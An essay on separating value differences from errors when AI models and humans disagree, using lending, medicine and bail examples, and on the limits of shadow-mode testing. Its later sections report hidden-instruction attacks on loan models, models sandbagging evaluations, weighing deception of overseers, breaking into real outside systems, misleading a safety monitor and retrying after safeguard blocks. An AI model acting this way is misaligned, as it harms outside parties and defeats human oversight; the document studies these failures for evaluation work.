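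Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer may choose the planner freely. The proof takes one line: pick a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Most of these pairs are absurd, so an obvious reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Once a program contains the behaviour, it needs very little extra code to produce any of these explanations of a bank's loan officers:

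- The officers want nothing and simply make the decisions they make.
- The officers want to make exactly those decisions, and they succeed every time.
- The officers want to avoid exactly those decisions, and they always do what they want least.

A sensible explanation of the officers' decisions also has an opposite that is almost as simple. Suppose the officers want the bank to make money and usually choose well. Write *R* for that aim, *p* for their planner and *p*(*R*) for their behaviour. Suppose instead that they want the bank to lose money (−*R*) and have a planner, −*p*, that serves any aim as badly as *p* serves it well. Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* so that applying it to −*R* gives *p*(*R*) again. Both explanations therefore predict the same decisions, and a preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to choose one over the other.

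The paper also argues that a sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the exact form of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest. A long explanation can still be the shortest one that produces complicated behaviour. If people act on aims and flawed reasoning, a program containing both might be the shortest available, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. But such a slight difference is weak evidence, since it can depend on the programming language, and the saboteur explanation would still be nearly as simple as the banker explanation.

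People nevertheless judge one another's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as a reasonable mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. A bank can safely assume that its officers are not trying to bankrupt it, which rules out sabotage. But the bank cannot tell from that assumption whether an officer who declined an applicant overestimated the risk or was unwilling to accept it.

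An observer can learn more from people's decisions by making stronger assumptions about how they decide. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) assumes that people choose the action with the lowest expected loss, given what they can know about the case. An observer who sees enough of their decisions can then work out, to any precision, how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other, provided the cases are uncertain enough. If the right decision is always obvious, no number of decisions will reveal the trade-off. For example, a lender with a 5% risk threshold and one with a 10% threshold would both approve an applicant with a 1% risk, but only the second would approve an applicant with a 7% risk. A bank that wants to learn about thresholds should therefore study many borderline files and few easy ones.

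The paper shows that exact recovery is still possible for some kinds of imperfect decision-makers. But no method that uses only decisions can detect a model that halves every estimate.

### Skill and thresholds on an accuracy curve

Outcomes add information that decisions lack. Suppose a bank knows which 100 of 1,000 applicants would default and which 900 would repay. The true-positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom a decision-maker declines, and the false-positive rate is the share of would-be repayers declined. A model that scores every applicant has one pair of rates for each possible threshold. Plotting these pairs gives the model's ROC curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC.

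| Decision-maker | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a 10% threshold | 70% | 20% |
| Model with a 5% threshold | 85% | 40% |
| Officer A | 85% | 40% |
| Officer B | 60% | 40% |

Officer A is on the model's curve. With a 10% threshold, the model will often disagree with A, but lowering the threshold to 5% would give it A's rates. Which of them does better depends on the cost of a default. The model approves 720 people who repay and 30 who default, while A approves 540 who repay and 15 who default. If the bank gains $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, the model earns $450,000 and A earns $405,000. If a default costs $19,000, the model earns $150,000 and A earns $255,000. They earn the same when a default costs $12,000, so the bank can't say which of them is right until it has decided what a default costs.

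Officer B is below the curve. Compared with the model at a 10% threshold, B declines twice as many good applicants and still approves more bad ones (40, against the model's 30). B is less skilled at telling good applicants from bad ones and does worse than the model whatever a default costs, so a different view of that cost can't justify B's decisions.

The curve has two limitations as a test of values. First, it depends only on how a decision-maker ranks applicants. If A is on the same curve as the model, they may differ in their thresholds or in the overall level of their risk estimates. For example, A may want the same 10% threshold but believe that everyone is twice as risky as they are. The bank needs A's estimates to determine which difference it is. Second, a decision-maker may be below the curve because they rank applicants less well or because they care about something besides default.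 An officer who ranks applicants as well as the model, but applies a generous threshold in a poor region and a strict one elsewhere, will usually end up below the curve and look less skilled than they are.

#### Radiologists who diagnose pneumonia

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so each radiologist should have seen a similar mix of healthy people and people with pneumonia. Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia far more often than others, and those who diagnosed it more also tended to miss more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in how cautious they were, so radiologists must also have differed in skill, which put them on different curves. The researchers estimate that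 differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

They also estimate that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that this leads the less skilled ones to diagnose more people. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) points out that the radiologists in this model know their reading is unreliable and compensate for it.

Two radiologists with the same values can therefore have different diagnosis rates. Suppose 8 of 100 patients with a faint shadow on the lung have pneumonia, and both radiologists diagnose anyone whose risk is above 5%. The less skilled one can't tell the patients apart, so gives them all a risk of 8% and diagnoses all 100. The more skilled one can pick out 12 patients, of whom 7 have pneumonia, and sees that the risk among the other 88 is about 1%, so diagnoses only the 12. Someone who saw only the two rates,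 100% and 12%, would probably think the less skilled radiologist was much more worried about missing a case.

#### Emergency physicians who test for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a different pattern to distinguish errors from differences in aims. Doctors who earn money from each test, or who are cautious, will have a lower threshold for testing, so they will test too many people but will not leave high-risk patients untested. If doctors overtest and undertest at the same time, a single wrong threshold can't be the whole explanation.

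The study covered 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked US hospital from 2010 to 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterization, which looks for blocked arteries, in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of tested patients then received treatment for a blockage. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using only information available at the start of each visit, and applied it to patients who were not in the training data.

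Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, below the common value-for-money limit of $150,000, but about 62% of tests exceeded that limit. The cost per year of life saved was $1.35 million among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and $46,017 among the fifth with the highest. Yet doctors tested only 38.3% of all patients whose predicted risk was as high as in that top fifth.

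The untested high-risk patients could have been safer than they looked, because doctors had seen them and the model had not. The researchers took this possibility seriously. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied about ten times as many positive tests among the high-risk untested as doctors had found among the tested, which is implausible. When the researchers added electrocardiograms for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. They therefore looked at what happened to the untested instead of trusting the predictions. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, compared with 1.1% of all the untested patients they considered eligible. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test at 2%. (This group was only 0.15% of the untested, but the next group, five times as large, had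 a rate of 6.8%.)

Doctors may also have recognised the danger and judged these patients too frail for treatment, which would be a reasonable choice rather than a mistake. But a doctor with any suspicion of a heart attack would at least order an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an electrocardiogram, 4.3% had a serious heart problem or died. The researchers also compared shifts, since some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of roughly a third. More testing had no clear effect on patients overall.

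This is strong evidence that doctors misjudged risk. It is less conclusive for patients whom no shift would have tested, because comparing shifts gives no information about them. A model with 49 variables best predicted the doctors' decisions, while predicting the actual results took 224. Doctors seem to have made these errors because they use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

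The loan table has a similar pattern, with many divergences in both directions. The bank still needs outcomes, and a reason to believe that the officers all use the same threshold, to show that either side misjudged the risk.

### Conditions for calling a decision a mistake

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any aims within a broad class, combined with accurate beliefs and any private information, could explain a person's decisions. If none could, he calls the decisions systematic prediction mistakes. The class includes aims that weigh false positives and false negatives differently for different groups of people.

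The researcher has to assume that some recorded characteristics affect the decision-maker's estimates but not their aims (an exclusion restriction). If every characteristic could affect the officers' aims, each type of applicant could have a separate threshold, and almost any set of decisions would make sense. The researcher also has to limit what the missing outcomes could be, for example by capping how many of the declined applicants could have defaulted. Otherwise, the researcher can't rule out that the officers somehow knew everyone they declined would default.

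To see how the two conditions work together, suppose a bank accepts that its officers may value lending in a poor region for its own sake, so it compares applicants only within that region. It assumes that an applicant's job history affects only the risk estimate. The officers approved some applicants with many short jobs, and 14% of them defaulted. They declined some applicants with one long job, of whom at most 9% would have defaulted. If the officers estimated risk accurately, approved everyone below a threshold, and declined everyone else, the threshold must be at least 14%, because the average risk of the people they approved can't exceed it. The threshold must also be at most 9%, because the average risk of the people they declined can't be below it. No threshold meets both requirements, whatever the officers learned in interviews.

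Rambachan applied this test to New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013, the period that Kleinberg and colleagues studied. He used differences in judges' leniency to bound how many detained defendants would have missed court if released. He found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Their beliefs about risk differed too little between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

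Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with all the judges together. According to Rambachan, that comparison must assume that judges share the same aims and have similar private information. His test examines each judge separately and allows aims to differ between judges and between groups of defendants. He found that replacing these judges' decisions only at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, never made the results worse and could improve them by up to 20% on a measure that combined missed court dates and detention. Replacing all of their decisions could make the results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight detention received.

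A failed test means that the person made mistakes or that the exclusion restriction was wrong. The restriction would be wrong, for example, if the officers disliked people who change jobs often, because job history would then affect their aims. A researcher can defend the restriction by citing previous research or laws about which characteristics should not matter. The researcher can also repeat the test with different restrictions and report how the result changes.

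### Tests for a shadow run

A bank can test explanations for a disagreement directly by running its model again on a changed file and asking an officer for an estimate, which isn't possible with court records alone. The order of the tests matters because each one rules out a cause that would confuse the results of the next. One example is the applicant with three short jobs, whose risk was 6% according to the model and 12% according to the officer.

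#### Equalise the information

Ludwig and Mullainathan note in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that judges rely on much more information than algorithms receive. An officer who has talked to the applicant also has much more information than the model. The bank can add the officer's notes to the file and run the model again. It can also give only the model's information to a different officer, since the original one can't forget the rest. If the disagreement disappears, missing information caused it. In the example, the log records that the officer had no extra information, so the bank can rule out this cause.

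#### Compare estimates before decisions

The model and the human should each state a probability before anyone discusses what to do. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, these predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the defendants had done. Without the recorded predictions, someone could have attributed any odd sentence to the judge's views on punishment rather than to a bad prediction.

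With a language model, the bank can also supply the probability. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses several versions of a question about a patient. One version includes a reference probability that the patient has the condition, and another includes the model's own estimate, obtained in a separate query. Neither version specifies how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the model has to make that trade-off itself.

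If the loan model declines the applicant when given a risk of 12%, the different estimates probably caused the divergence. Default rates among past borrowers with similar job histories can then help show which estimate was better. If 11% of them defaulted, the model was probably wrong, and if 6% did, the officer probably was. If the model still approves the loan at 12%, the bank should examine the approval threshold. If the model changes its decision when given its own figure of 6%, its stated probability may not be the one it acts on, and the bank should not rely on it to explain the original decision.

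#### Vary the threshold

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, looks for the single threshold on each model's own probability estimates that best reproduces its decisions about which patients to refer. The threshold implies how heavily the model weighs a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral. The study then checks how often the model's decisions agree with the threshold.

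Suppose a cut-off of 10% on a loan model's stated default probabilities reproduces 96 of its 100 decisions. The model acts as if a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, and the bank can compare this ratio with its own. If the best cut-off reproduces only 70 decisions, the model has no stable trade-off based on its stated estimates alone that the bank could compare.

The bank should then tell the model to use thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15% and see whether its decisions follow. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares instructed thresholds with those inferred from models' actions, which would match if a model followed its instructions perfectly. A loan model that changes its decisions correctly may have diverged only because nobody had told it the bank's threshold. One that stays at 10% whatever the instruction could have a fixed trade-off or be bad at applying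 numbers. If the bank states both figures and the model can explain that 8% is above a 5% limit but approves the loan anyway, poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause.

Officers can take part too, by deciding a set of borderline files with the risk written at the top. If the bank's threshold is 10% and an officer declines applicants whose stated risk is 7%, the officer is probably stricter than the bank or does not trust the stated risk. A short question can check whether the officer trusts it.

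#### Alter one feature

Changing a single fact in an applicant's file shows whether that fact affects the model's estimate, its threshold or both. The bank might change the applicant's region from a rich one to a poor one, and nothing else. If the model's estimate stays at 8% but its decision changes from decline to approve, it seems to value lending in the poor region. If the estimate changes as well, the region may only be a clue about risk. This directly checks the kind of exclusion restriction that Rambachan has to assume. The bank can run the model on both versions of a file separately, but an officer who saw both would notice the change, so the bank should give the versions to different officers at random.

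In medicine, changing a patient's stated wishes is a useful test because it can alter the best treatment without altering the diagnosis. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) studies how clinical language models respond to such wishes. The model gives a score from 1 to 5 for how aggressive its recommendation is, and reports whether the patient's values influenced it. A hospital could check that report against the scores. If the score is 4 both for a patient who wants every available treatment and for one who wants to avoid surgery, there is little reason to trust a report that their values were taken into account. The same score would be correct, though, if surgery were the only reasonable option for both patients.

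#### Restate the instruction

Disagreements caused by an ambiguous policy can look like differences in values. The bank can replace its vague rule against "unstable income" with a precise one, such as requiring a minimum total income in each of the past three years, and ask the model and a new officer to decide the same cases. If they now agree, the wording was probably the problem. But a rule that leaves no room for judgement could make them agree even if their values differ, so the managers should check that the new rule expresses what they meant.

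The bank should also test the model with different wordings of the same instruction. For example, telling a model that a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns is equivalent to telling it to approve applicants whose default risk is below 10%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* uses both kinds of prompt, one giving the costs of mistakes and the other giving the matching probability thresholds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that weaker models' thresholds shifted systematically between wordings that should have been equivalent. Such a shift is a model error, so the bank should not take the threshold from one wording as evidence of what the model values.

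The same paper suggests that even weaker models have something like degrees of belief, because one underlying quantity can explain how their actions vary across the wordings. But these models may not hold their beliefs as probabilities. A language model's answer to "what is the risk?" is therefore useful but indirect evidence about the estimate behind its decision.

#### Ask the principals

If the estimates agree and the thresholds still differ, the bank has to ask its managers what they want. It is better to ask how many good loans they would give up to avoid one default than to ask "how risk-averse are we?", which will produce vague answers. A manager who would give up nine has a threshold of 10%, and one who would give up nineteen has a threshold of 5%. Several managers should answer separately, without knowing which threshold is the model's. This test comes last because managers' time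 is expensive and because earlier tests will have removed many cases that had nothing to do with values.

The results point to different causes:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The disagreement disappears when both sides have the same file | Missing information |
| Estimates differ, and outcomes support the officer's | Model error |
| Estimates differ, and outcomes support the model's | Human error |
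| The model decides differently under equivalent wordings | Model error |
| An officer reverses a decision on an identical file | Human error, in the form of inconsistency |
| A more precise policy brings the two sides together | Ambiguous instructions |
| Estimates agree, and each side keeps to a different threshold | Differing values |
| Estimates differ, and no outcomes exist for similar cases | Undecided |
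| Stated estimates do not fit the decisions of the side that made them | Undecided |
| The principals give conflicting trade-offs | Undecided until they settle on one |

One file can rarely show whether a divergence comes from a difference in values or an error. If an applicant defaults, that is consistent with both a 6% and a 12% estimate of the risk. The bank should group similar divergences and look for a consistent result across dozens of them. It should also expect mixed causes, since a model can both underestimate the risk of seasonal workers and have too high a threshold for everyone.

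### Whose values count

A difference in values shows misalignment only when someone has specified whose values the model should serve. In the loan example, the model's threshold is 10%, and the officer declines an applicant at 8% whom the model would approve. The log of this disagreement is the same whether the bank wants a threshold of 5% or 10%. If the bank wants 5%, the model is misaligned and the officer is following the bank's aims. If it wants 10%, the model is aligned and the officer is too strict.

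Hospitals have a harder task because they answer to several groups whose aims can conflict, as the heart-attack study shows. In the second-lowest of the five risk groups, testing cost $318,603 for each year of life saved. An insurer with a limit of $150,000 would want a model to advise against most of those tests. A patient who pays little of the cost may still want the test. The hospital may earn money from it, and the physician may be thinking about the last heart attack they missed. Advice against the test would therefore match what the insurer wants but could conflict with what the patient, the hospital and the physician want.

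Mullainathan and Obermeyer include this conflict in their model of physicians' decisions by subtracting any private benefit of testing from its cost. For example, if a test is worth its cost to society at a risk of 10% or more, and the physician gains 40% of that cost from each test, the physician's own threshold is about 6%. For patients between 6% and 10%, the physician would order the test and a model that serves society's aims would not. A shadow-mode report that took the physician as the standard would count each of these cases as a test the model missed.

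Instructions to a model often leave such conflicts open. The one in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* tells the model that it assists a physician and should take a patient's stated preferences explicitly into account, but does not specify whose view should prevail if the patient wants to avoid an operation that the physician recommends. A hospital that adopts a similar instruction should decide this before calling either recommendation misaligned. The answer is usually clear when a competent adult refuses surgery, because the patient has the right to refuse, but much less clear when a patient wants a test that the insurer considers wasteful.

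Some human preferences should not count. A New York judge who detained people before trial to punish them was departing from the law's narrow aim, however sincere the judge's views. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a finding that immigration judges were 7% less likely to rule in an applicant's favour when the outdoor temperature was 10 degrees higher. A model should not copy this pattern. A bank also should not treat an officer's preference for friends, or for applicants of one race, as a value difference that deserves a compromise.

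A bank can reduce later arguments by naming its principals for each part of the decision before the run begins. Its owners might ordinarily accept a risk of up to 10%, while a public body that guarantees loans in a poor region accepts up to 15% there. An applicant from that region with a 12% risk should get a loan under the guarantee scheme but be declined outside it. If the officer approves this applicant under the scheme and the model declines, the model is misaligned with the public body, even though it applied the owners' threshold correctly.

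## What agreement with humans cannot rule out

Serious misalignment in a bank's loan model may be hidden among the 8,600 cases where the model and the officers agreed, while the bank investigates the cases where they disagreed. Or it may appear only in situations that never came up during the run.

### Rare failures

Suppose the bank worries that its model might obey instructions hidden in an application, such as a line of white text telling it to approve the loan. No such failure occurs in 10,000 applications. If each application has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* applications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

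*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 10,000 applications the limit is 0.03%, so a run without failures is still compatible with 300 failures in a million decisions. (When *n* is large, the formula is approximately 3/*n*.) To bring the limit down to one in a million, the bank would need about 3 million applications without a failure, which would take 75 years at 10,000 applications every three months.

Most of the applications also provide no evidence about hidden instructions, because they contain none. If only 20 of the 10,000 contain them, *n* is 20 and the limit is about 14%. Such applications may become more common once the model goes live, since applicants who learn that a model decides have more reason to hide instructions. If 1,000 applicants did so, a 14% failure rate would mean about 140 improper approvals.

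The bank can get a better answer by writing its own test files. If the model resists hidden instructions in 300 of them, the limit falls to 1%. These files may look artificial, though, which is a problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

The formula assumes that reviewers would notice every failure. If they would notice only half, the limits roughly double. The formula also assumes that future applications will resemble those in the run. A run in a prosperous year contains no applications from a recession, and collecting more from the same year won't add any.

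Figures from the AI company Anthropic show how rare a serious failure can be in a large set of records. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models had broken into real outside systems. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have missed all six about 64% of the time. Even the full review missed some records, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

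The rate can be much higher when every case offers the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The two rates come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but a low rate across all cases does not guarantee a low rate in the few that offer the opportunity.

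### Mistakes that the model and the humans share

Suppose every application has one right answer. In each divergence, exactly one side is then wrong, and in each agreement, both sides are right or both are wrong. It follows that

officers' errors + model's errors = divergences + 2 × shared errors.

The log shows only that there were 1,400 divergences. The officers could have made 800 errors and the model 600, with none in common. Or the officers could have made 1,800 and the model 1,600, with 1,000 in common. The loan table would be the same in both cases.

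A bank that tries to reduce divergences can therefore make its model worse. Suppose it retrains the model to copy the officers' past decisions:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model's errors | 800 | 1,000 |
| Shared errors | 200 | 800 |
| Divergences | 1,400 | 400 |

The model makes more mistakes than before, but a manager who looked only at its disagreements with humans would see a great improvement. Experts who review the agreements can find some of the shared errors, as long as they don't make the same ones.

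#### When the recorded outcome is wrong too

Comparing decisions with outcomes does not solve the problem if the bank or hospital records the wrong outcome. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems choose patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a proxy for how ill the patient was.

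Sicker patients usually cost more, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

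A silent trial could easily have missed the problem. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can see a doctor easily and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other can't and will cost $6,000. The algorithm predicts these costs correctly and ranks the first patient higher. A nurse who judges need by how often patients have visited the clinic ranks them the same way, so the log records an agreement. A year later, the bills match the predictions. Both the nurse's judgment and the recorded costs support the ranking, even though it wrongly treats the second patient as less in need of care.

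The algorithm predicted costs well, but if the health system wanted to help the sickest patients, the algorithm was misaligned because cost was the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because they also had direct signs of illness, such as evidence that a patient's condition was out of control.

A bank can look for a similar fault by comparing its model with a measure that neither the model nor the officers aimed at. For example, if both judge loans by missed payments in the first year, the bank could examine total losses on loans made five years ago. It should do this separately for different kinds of borrower, because a target can work well on average but badly for one group. The second measure may also have faults, but it can reveal disagreements that don't show up under the first.

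### Conduct that depends on power and consequences

In shadow mode, the model's decisions have no effect, so the bank can't see how the model would act if they did. This hardly matters for a simple scoring model, which gives the same file the same score whether or not anyone acts on it. It matters much more for a language model agent that chooses a series of actions, such as requesting documents, editing customer records and sending money.

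In a shadow run, such an agent never has permission to send money, so it has no chance to misuse that permission. Nobody sees its requests until later, so nobody refuses them, and the bank does not learn whether the agent would accept a refusal or look for a way around it. The agent also does not see the effects of its actions. If it froze a real customer's account by mistake and the customer complained, it might correct the mistake, ignore the complaint or edit the record to hide what it had done, but a shadow log would contain only the proposal to freeze the account.

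The agent may also infer that nothing it proposes takes effect, perhaps because the word "shadow" appears in its instructions or because it asks for payslips several times and never receives any. It could then become careless and, for example, propose sending $50,000 to an account it hadn't checked, although it would have checked if the money were real. The log would make the agent look worse than it would be in real use.

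Deliberate concealment would have the opposite effect, making the agent look better in the log than it later behaves. An agent that wanted control of the bank's payments might check every account during the shadow run because it expected a good record to earn it that control. Like the first agent, it would be responding to its situation, but it would also be trying to mislead the bank.

#### Evidence that models respond to oversight and incentives

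OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons beyond the task scenario itself about how someone might grade or monitor it. This is broader than evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that knows it is in real use but follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation is also metagaming. Such a model might behave well in a shadow run, where it expects people to read the log, and badly where it believes nobody will.

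The research focused on OpenAI's o3 and an earlier version of it that had not yet received safety training. In one test, the instructions said that scoring too high on a set of questions would stop the model from being deployed. The released o3 took the misaligned action of deliberately doing badly in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% for the earlier version. In a variant of the test, scoring too low would stop deployment. During training, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the version of the test where doing badly was useful. This is good evidence that a model's reasoning can depend on what it stands to gain, although the consequences existed only in the instructions.

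Some evidence also suggests that models consider deceiving the people who oversee them. In another test, a model answered a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which could deny it upgrades. In one example, the earlier version of o3 reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy. It then raised the risk that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. Concealment seems to occur outside this kind of test too. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had tried to hide its rule-breaking.

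Better behaviour after safety training is hard to interpret. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, the early version of o3 took misaligned actions in 95.2% of samples and the released version in 0.7%. Metagaming in its written reasoning also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its reasoning about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

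Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its internal coding agents and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed examples showed awareness of the deployment environment.

### Models that discounted evidence that their surroundings were real

The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show what can happen when a model treats real actions as if they had no consequences. Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the four incidents in September 2026. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret piece of data in a fictional company's systems. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

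In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to enter a real security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the evidence in the incident came from real systems, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model could recognise such evidence but kept explaining it away, and it clearly identified real evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

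The company then replayed the incident with changes. Just before the point where the model had committed to the upload, the company added stronger evidence that the systems were real. This raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went beyond the exercise about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. When the company added a line saying explicitly that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

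The other incidents had different causes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. It attacked several systems before recognising a real company and stopping. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outside systems as part of the exercise, but it tried to abandon the task several times.

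None of these incidents happened in shadow mode, but they make it unsafe to assume that an agent that proposes harmful actions in shadow mode would avoid them once the actions were real. For example, someone at the bank might excuse a proposal to use another customer's password because the agent "knew it was only a test", but Mythos 5 used a real company's password while producing much the same excuse.

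#### Whether Mythos 5 was hiding what it knew

In July Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later decided that the models' writing alone did not justify such a strong claim. In its September assessment, it instead attributed the attacks to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

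Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence of the actions and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Some results still raise doubts about whether Mythos 5's statements were sincere. When Anthropic interrupted the record to ask about harm, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers, but in 27% when Anthropic promised that the model's operators would not read the answer. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tools' output described them as real. These tools can produce made-up content, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for self-serving reasoning but weak for deliberate deception.

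The model's reasoning also misled an automated monitor for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the reasoning but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. People who review a shadow log could make the same mistake, so they should judge an agent's proposed actions before reading its reasoning.

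#### How conduct changes over a long task

Mythos 5 also became less responsive to instructions as it continued. Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model could interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. In a shadow run where a person takes each real step, the model would have less chance to become unresponsive in this way, just as a driving system has less chance to drift out of its lane while a person steers.

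Limited tests suggest how a model might respond to resistance. When a safety system in Anthropic's coding product blocked Mythos 5, the model often made simple changes and tried something similar. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on a real company. A shadow log might contain the same first proposal from both models and not show how differently they would respond to a refusal.

#### Testing whether decisions depend on consequences

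A bank can adapt Anthropic's method. It could give the model the same 1,000 loan files three times, once with a note that its decisions are final, once with a note that they are only logged, and once with no note. It should also run some files several times with the same note to see how much the decisions vary by chance. If the model approves 68% of applicants when its decisions are only logged and 60% when they are final, its decisions in an ordinary shadow run probably differ from those it would make in use.

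If the decisions stay the same, the model may be consistent, or it may not believe the notes. Even a change in what the model writes about its situation would not show which explanation is right, because Mythos 5 became much more likely to acknowledge that a system might be real without changing what it did.

Simulations have a similar problem. Anthropic built artificial versions of the hacking exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its environment was fake. This time it was correct, so the results can't show what the newer models would do on real systems. Anthropic had already found milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but its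 usual pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One reason is that none of them combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

Building a test from real conversations makes it harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method like shadow mode that uses past conversations instead of live ones. The researchers take a real conversation with an older model, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next reply, which the user never sees. Other models then search these replies for bad behaviour, and the researchers use the rates to forecast how often the new model will behave badly after release.

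In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5. They forecast how the three later versions, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, would behave, then compared the forecasts with what each model did in real use.

#### How often models recognised a test

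The researchers asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its work came from tests or real use. They also used automated monitors to search its reasoning for signs that it was thinking about tests or oversight.

| | Simulated deployment | Real use | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.12% | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model wrote that it was in an alignment test | 0.007% | 0.018% | 0% to 26.8% |
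| Model reasoned about oversight or grading | 0.076% | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The copies often recognised traditional tests from obvious features, such as exam-style questions. When they mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulated conversations seem about as natural to the model as real ones. This is encouraging for shadow mode too, because a shadow model also receives real cases.

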